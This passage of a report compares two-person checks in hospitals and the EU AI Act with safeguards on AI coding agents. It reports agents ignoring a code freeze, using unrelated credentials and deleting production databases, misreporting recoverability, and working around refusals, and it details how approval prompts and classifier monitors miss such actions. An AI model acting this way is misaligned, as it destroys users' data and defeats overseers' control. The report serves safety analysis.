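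Working conditions can also make double-checking difficult. In one British survey that Zhao and colleagues include, 85% of 48 children's nurses named interruptions as a barrier and 65% said a second nurse was not always available. In a separate observational study, nurses completed most steps of the check at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation in only 30% of cases. Independence should help most with calculations, because two people who each work out the answer are unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistake.

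At the Sydney hospital, a second check took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nursing hours a day. That excludes the time to find the second nurse, who may have to stop caring for another patient. Westbrook points out that patients can wait longer for pain relief or urgent antibiotics as a result.

### The case for better checks

ISMP replies that hospitals should do fewer checks and do them properly. It cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95% of errors, enough to reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%.

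The 95% results come from dispensing and pharmacy work, where conditions for checking are better. Alsulami and colleagues note that pharmacies often put finished items in a separate area for checking, which gives the checker some distance from the person who prepared them. Ward nurses usually stand next to each other. ISMP's table of studies also includes much lower figures, so 95% is better read as what a good arrangement can achieve than as the normal benefit of adding a second nurse.

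One of those studies shows how much the form of the check matters. Ten Canadian nurses used two checklists to look for planted errors in chemotherapy. With the old list, they caught 3 of 20 cases in which the medicine was meant for a different patient. With a new list that had a specific item for the patient's identity, they caught 16 of 20, without the help of an additional person.

ISMP also distinguishes errors that come from one person from errors that come from something both checkers share. If a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague will probably not make the same mistake. But a confusing label can mislead both nurses, so even an independent check can fail. Bar-code scanning avoids some of these shared failures because the scanner compares codes on the medicine and the patient's wristband with the electronic record, instead of reading the label as a person would.

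*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compared units of an academic medical center before and after they introduced scanning. According to Digital Health, observers watched more than 14,000 doses, and non-timing errors fell from 11.5% to 6.8%, a relative reduction of 41%. This is a larger effect than the Sydney researchers found for mandatory double checks. But the units were not randomized, and the center introduced bar codes as part of an electronic medication system, so scanning may not account for the whole reduction.

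A barcode scanner will accept a wrong prescription if the medicine matches it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes other problems with scanning, such as wristband printers that failed, laptops that staff had borrowed for other work, and labels made unreadable by spilled medicine. Most of the evidence that scanning helps comes from the United States, according to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*.

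ISMP therefore prefers using scanning to confirm the drug and the patient, and having an independent nurse check for errors such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump. It also warns against putting too many checks on one step. In its example, a prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated or checked a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody has checked that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment plan.

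Westbrook would go further and let nurses decide when they need a second check. The Sydney results for optional checks give this some support. But a nurse who is confidently wrong will not ask for one, so there is still a case for requiring an independent check where one error could kill and no machine can catch it.

### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a second-person check on certain identifications made by AI systems. Under Article 14(5), which Blue Note Logic reproduces, an organization may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

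The rule covers remote biometric identification, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission gives the example of matching a face from a security camera against pictures from the internet. The definition excludes systems that verify a person's claimed identity, and also a camera at a stadium entrance that people must step in front of to get in.

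According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act bans remote identification only when the system works in real time, in a publicly accessible place, and for law enforcement. Article 14(5) governs uses that remain legal.

The two-person requirement has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception may remove the second check from some of the people who most need it. The best argument for the exception is urgency. For example, a delay could be fatal when police are searching for a kidnapped child.

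The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, so the earlier date applies to remote biometric identification.

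### What "separately" would have to mean

Article 14(5) does not define "separately". Under the weakest reading, two employees could look at the same screen, see the software's proposed match and each click "confirm". Both would be primed, because they would see the proposed match before making their own comparison.

In a stronger version, each reviewer would record a decision before seeing the other's decision or the software's confidence score. The screen could show the camera image beside several similar faces, with a "none of these" option, instead of one proposed match, so that reviewers have to make the identification themselves rather than just accept the software's.

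Even then, the same blurred image or close resemblance might mislead both reviewers, just as a confusing label can mislead both people doing a hospital check. At least one reviewer should therefore have other evidence, such as information on whether the person could have been in that place at that time.

Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer would wrongly accept 10% of them. One reviewer would let through 100. Two independent reviewers would let through 10, but if they shared 60% of their mistakes, as the nurses in the 2026 trial roughly did, they would let through about 62. The example suggests that the benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on how "separately" the two reach their decisions, though nobody has shown that people comparing faces share as many mistakes as nurses do.

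A written policy is unlikely to be enough, since nurses at the Sydney hospital followed a detailed one for only 1% of doses. The software should enforce the separation by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has entered one. Reviewers also need few enough cases to examine each properly, or they will develop the same approval fatigue as people who supervise AI agents. A log with two names on every match would show only that two people had clicked, so an organization could test the checks by occasionally inserting known false matches and counting how many each reviewer, and each pair, accepts.

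## AI agents that delete files and databases

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, tests and runs software. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by running commands, sometimes hundreds of them. Most are harmless, but some can delete a folder or a company's database. Agents usually ask for confirmation through an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action. The prompt helps only if the user has the time and information to notice a mistake.

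### How a coding agent gets its authority

A coding agent consists of an AI model that proposes commands and a harness, an ordinary program that runs them. The harness usually runs them with the user's own privileges, which violates the principle of least privilege unless somebody adds limits. If the user can delete a folder, so can the agent. If a file on the computer holds a password for a live database, the agent may be able to read the file and use the password.

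Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the limits in six widely used harnesses and found three kinds:

- Rules for built-in tools, such as a file editor, allow an action, refuse it or ask the user, often depending on the folder.
- Filters cover the shell, through which the agent can run any other program. They compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, but the text does not always reveal what the command will do.
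- Sandboxes restrict which files a command can reach. One harness had no sandbox, three left it off unless the user turned it on, and two turned it on but offered to rerun a failed command outside it.

Users also write instructions, such as "ask before you delete anything", in the chat or in a file that the model reads. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, because the harness does not check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Fourteen let users write policies, usually in ordinary language, which the paper considers "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

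### A code freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that the app, its database and the agent were all inside Replit. After nine days, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent then ran commands that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

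The freeze and the order to show changes first were only instructions, because the agent could still change the database. Fortune (2025) calls the freeze a protective measure, which makes it sound like a technical block. Lemkin already had evidence that the agent might not obey a freeze. In his post announcing the deletion, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces, he complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

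No barrier separated development from production, the live system that users depend on. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. With read-only access, the agent could not have erased anything in production, even if it ignored the freeze.

The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, and he seems to have believed it at first. Replit did recover the records, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to return an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. The agent's statement was a poor basis for deciding what to do next, because the agent had also made the mistake.

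### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent came from Cursor, which makes programming tools, and ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

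1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found that a credential did not match.
2. Without asking, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes.
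4. It sent Railway a single deletion command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's most recent other backup was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the data was eventually recovered.

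Cursor and PocketOS had each given the agent written rules against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, but nothing enforced those rules by blocking the command. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, but Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge advises caution about details from the chatbot. A model can write a plausible explanation of an action afterwards, whether or not that explanation describes what led to it. The criticisms of the token and the missing confirmation don't depend on the agent's explanation.

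Crane wants Railway to require confirmation before a deletion, for example by making the user type the volume's name. This would help a person who had clicked the wrong button, but an agent can type the name too. Crane also suggests approval by text message or email, which is better as long as the agent can't read the messages, because a person then has to approve the deletion.

### A deletion that the owner watched

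Two months earlier, an agent destroyed a production system while a person was watching. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records what it manages in a state file.

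Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer so that the agent could compare them. The agent unpacked them and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system of an online course platform.

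The agent then announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because removing the duplicates that way would be cleaner. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

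The small setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributes the loss, started the sequence of events but by itself only created duplicates. If the newer state file had still been in place, the same "destroy" command should have removed the duplicates and left the course platform alone.

An approval prompt for "destroy" would probably not have helped, because Grigorev had read the agent's announcement and agreed with it. Like the officer in Hawaii, he acted on a false belief instead of making a slip. He could have noticed the mistake if he had seen a list of what the command would delete, since the course database would have been on it.

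The missing limit was again separation. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### What 290 reports have in common

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They removed duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels.

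Of the reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrations of an attack and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Each report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model | 168 |
| – took an action the user did not intend | 130 |
| – did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| – followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| The harness | 218 |
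| – had a guardrail that failed | 147 |
| – had fixed rules that were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – approval was automatic | 80 |
| – the prompt was uninformative | 31 |

The 56 reports of ignored instructions show that the Replit freeze was not an isolated failure. In 28 of them, the harness had shortened a long conversation to save space, which removed the instruction from the text available to the model. A better model would not solve this, because it would not have the instruction either.

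Failures of user review contributed to a little over a third of the reports. In most of these, users were not asked for confirmation because they had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The 31 uninformative prompts showed a command whose effects the user could not work out, such as one that runs a script without showing its contents. Six reports involved both problems.

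These are counts of reports, not accident rates. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small one, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm. Claude Code has the most reports, 97, but that may be because more people use it.

Agents were also poor at detecting the damage. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss.

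### How people answer approval prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

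The practitioners said they were more careful with riskier requests. About 77% checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. They also considered whether they could undo the action. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports from volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most programmers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove approval fatigue. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

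The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline within a session is good evidence of approval fatigue. Therac-25 operators had a similar problem with the "proceed" key.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent originally asked permission for every file change and shell command by default, so users could not start a long task and leave. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, used as a classifier, answers most of these permission prompts. In August the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

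Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to influence the classifier to approve an action. This makes the classifier's judgment more independent of the agent's, much as a second nurse's check in a hospital is more independent when the first nurse's answer is withheld.

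The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones. The second rechecks what the first flags, which cut that share to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

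In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the changes' history. A more cautious classifier would catch some of these mistakes, but would also block more of the work users want.

Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that it gave the 1,053 testers, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The published counts also show what would happen if a command needed approval from both the classifier and a tester.

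| Who refused the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Classifier and tester | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, and adding the tester would have reduced that to 110. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A second approval from a tired user would therefore have removed only about 5% of the remaining risk, and it would have brought back all the prompts.

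Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it chose a comparison that reflects hurried approval rather than careful review. It acknowledges that someone who examines every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode, and it recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Narrow credentials prevent some deletions without requiring a person's approval. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which an agent runs under its user's identity and submits jobs with a token issued to that user. The agent can't use another scientist's privileges, and the computing center can trace each job to a person. But the agent still has all of its user's authority. To prevent the PocketOS deletion, the token would also have had to be limited to the task.

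Limiting an agent's access takes work, because someone has to decide in advance what the task needs. If the limits are too tight, the agent fails or asks for more access, and users may respond by removing the protection. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. None of these sources measures how many accidents narrow credentials prevent, though such credentials would have helped in all three deletions described above.

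Deny and allow rules are more flexible. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend applying the deny rules first, then the allow rules, and sending only the remaining actions to a person. This order prevents a broad allow rule from overriding a specific prohibition.

How well a rule limits an agent depends on how the rule identifies actions. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter failed because it checked the text of a command instead of its effect. Rules about files are more dependable, because a rule such as "nothing may change this folder" applies to every program.

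Users also find rules hard to write. Salerno and colleagues summarize an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer excessive actions than individual approval or automated review did. Most participants set most of their rules to "ask me", so the agent still asked for approval, and they approved most of the excessive actions. About half of Claude Code's active users had written a rule to always allow certain shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

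### Fewer prompts with more information

Asking the user to approve only irreversible actions should reduce fatigue. If an agent takes 200 actions and 4 are irreversible, the user answers 4 prompts instead of 200. But Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so the prompts would also have to be better. Somebody also has to determine which actions are irreversible. At PocketOS, Railway could have identified the deletion as irreversible more reliably than the agent, because Railway knew the backups were on the same volume.

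*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that show users the consequences of an agent's request. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

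| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's rules and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organizing that information around the consequence may have helped further, but only 20 people saw each version, so the difference could be due to chance.

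Better prompts also have drawbacks. The last version took 17 seconds longer than the first, or almost half an hour more over 100 prompts, and it led people to refuse about 6% more of the harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, and people behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 190 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one they stopped. That tradeoff might be reasonable for deleting a database, but not for every file change.

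Hossain and colleagues also tested using the program that supplied the consequences to block actions automatically. With two small AI models, this reduced the unsafe actions carried out from 110 in 240 runs to 13, while completed harmless tasks fell from 214 to 206. The results depended on a complete record of what the agent had done. When the record had gaps and the program blocked all uncertain cases, the agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

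Another option is to have users approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, although many of the rejections may be about design rather than safety. A plan can also reveal that steps which look harmless individually are harmful together.

Approving a plan offers little protection if the agent can depart from it. The PocketOS agent decided to delete the volume only after it ran into a problem, so a plan approved earlier would not have included the deletion. The harness would have to compare each later action with the plan and ask for approval again if the action wasn't in it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end, by which point one early error could have spoiled everything after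 it.

### Undo in place of approval

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets an agent work without asking about each change. It keeps the changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. After every command, the agent sees which files have changed and can return to an earlier version.

A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a program for tidying code that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code stopped to prompt the user in one task and failed to prevent the damage in the other ten. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it wrongly treated the damage as a normal part of the job, but the user's real files were intact.

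On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted users 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rate was about the same. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also averaged 0.4 because it ran commands in a sandbox first. The YoloFS figure counts only requests that hold up the agent, so it leaves out the final review. A user who accepts everything without looking would still lose the files in the three tasks that the agent misjudged. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and damage is easier to spot in a small project.

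Undo reduces the harm from an accident rather than its probability, so harmless work can continue. This fits the comparison at the start of this report, where a second confirmation wasn't worth the trouble for deleting a file with a backup. But nobody can undo the disclosure of a password, so YoloFS still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files. It also can't reverse a command sent to a database on another company's computers.

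For a remote database, the equivalent is a backup that the agent can't delete. Grigorev and Crane both had backups, but the command that destroyed their data also destroyed the backups. Grigorev has since added copies that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works.

The accounts allow a rough judgment of what each remedy would have done in the three deletions.

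| Remedy | Replit | PocketOS | Grigorev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, with a separate account for the new site |
| Prompt showing only the command | Probably, since any change during a freeze was suspicious | Doubtful, because the command identified the volume only by a code | Probably not, since he had agreed to "destroy" |
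| Prompt showing the consequences | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | Limited the loss | Would have limited the loss | Limited the loss, thanks to Amazon's hidden copy |

### When an agent tries another way

Harm caused by a coding agent falls between an accident and an attack. The agent may not be trying to cause harm but, unlike a short circuit, it can keep working toward its goal after a refusal. When one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, it stopped making them but continued the task, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

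This persistence is often useful. If a user refuses to let an agent read a password file, the agent may find a way to finish the job without the password. Anthropic designed auto mode to encourage this by telling the agent why an action was refused and instructing it to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. This instruction is again only a request to the model, so auto mode also forces the agent to stop and ask a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

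The limit on refusals matters because repeated attempts weaken a check that would be adequate for a single accident. If a check misses a dangerous action with probability *p*, and an agent makes up to *n* different dangerous attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Because the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, assuming that every attempt is equally dangerous and the misses are independent. The real figure is probably much lower, since agents usually switch to something safer after being blocked. A nuclear weapon's strong link prevents repeated attempts by locking after one wrong event, but a coding agent that stopped permanently at its first refusal would be of little use.

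In a clearer example, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent failed to log in to a service partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking the user. Auto mode is designed to block such a search because the credentials may have been meant for a different task. Salerno and colleagues add that agents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations also worked around limits.

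Some protections that work well against a mistake may therefore be too weak for an agent. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, which stops a single mistaken command. But anyone with sufficient privileges can turn it off, and an agent with those privileges might do so if the protection blocked its task. He also set a stronger limit by no longer letting agents run Terraform commands.

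Designers can reduce accidental deletions by enforcing the limit at the file system or database they want to protect. If a database rejects all deletions from the agent's account, the agent cannot get around the limit by trying another method. A filter on commands, by contrast, has to recognize each method separately. The agent must also be unable to change the limit or obtain a more powerful credential. The agent at PocketOS obtained such a credential.

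Users also need a clearer way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An agent told "You may not read this password file" could still look for the same password elsewhere. To prevent that, the user could say "do not do anything that requires my password." The agent could ignore this instruction if it were only a sentence in the chat, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze, so the harness would have to enforce it as a rule for the rest of the task.
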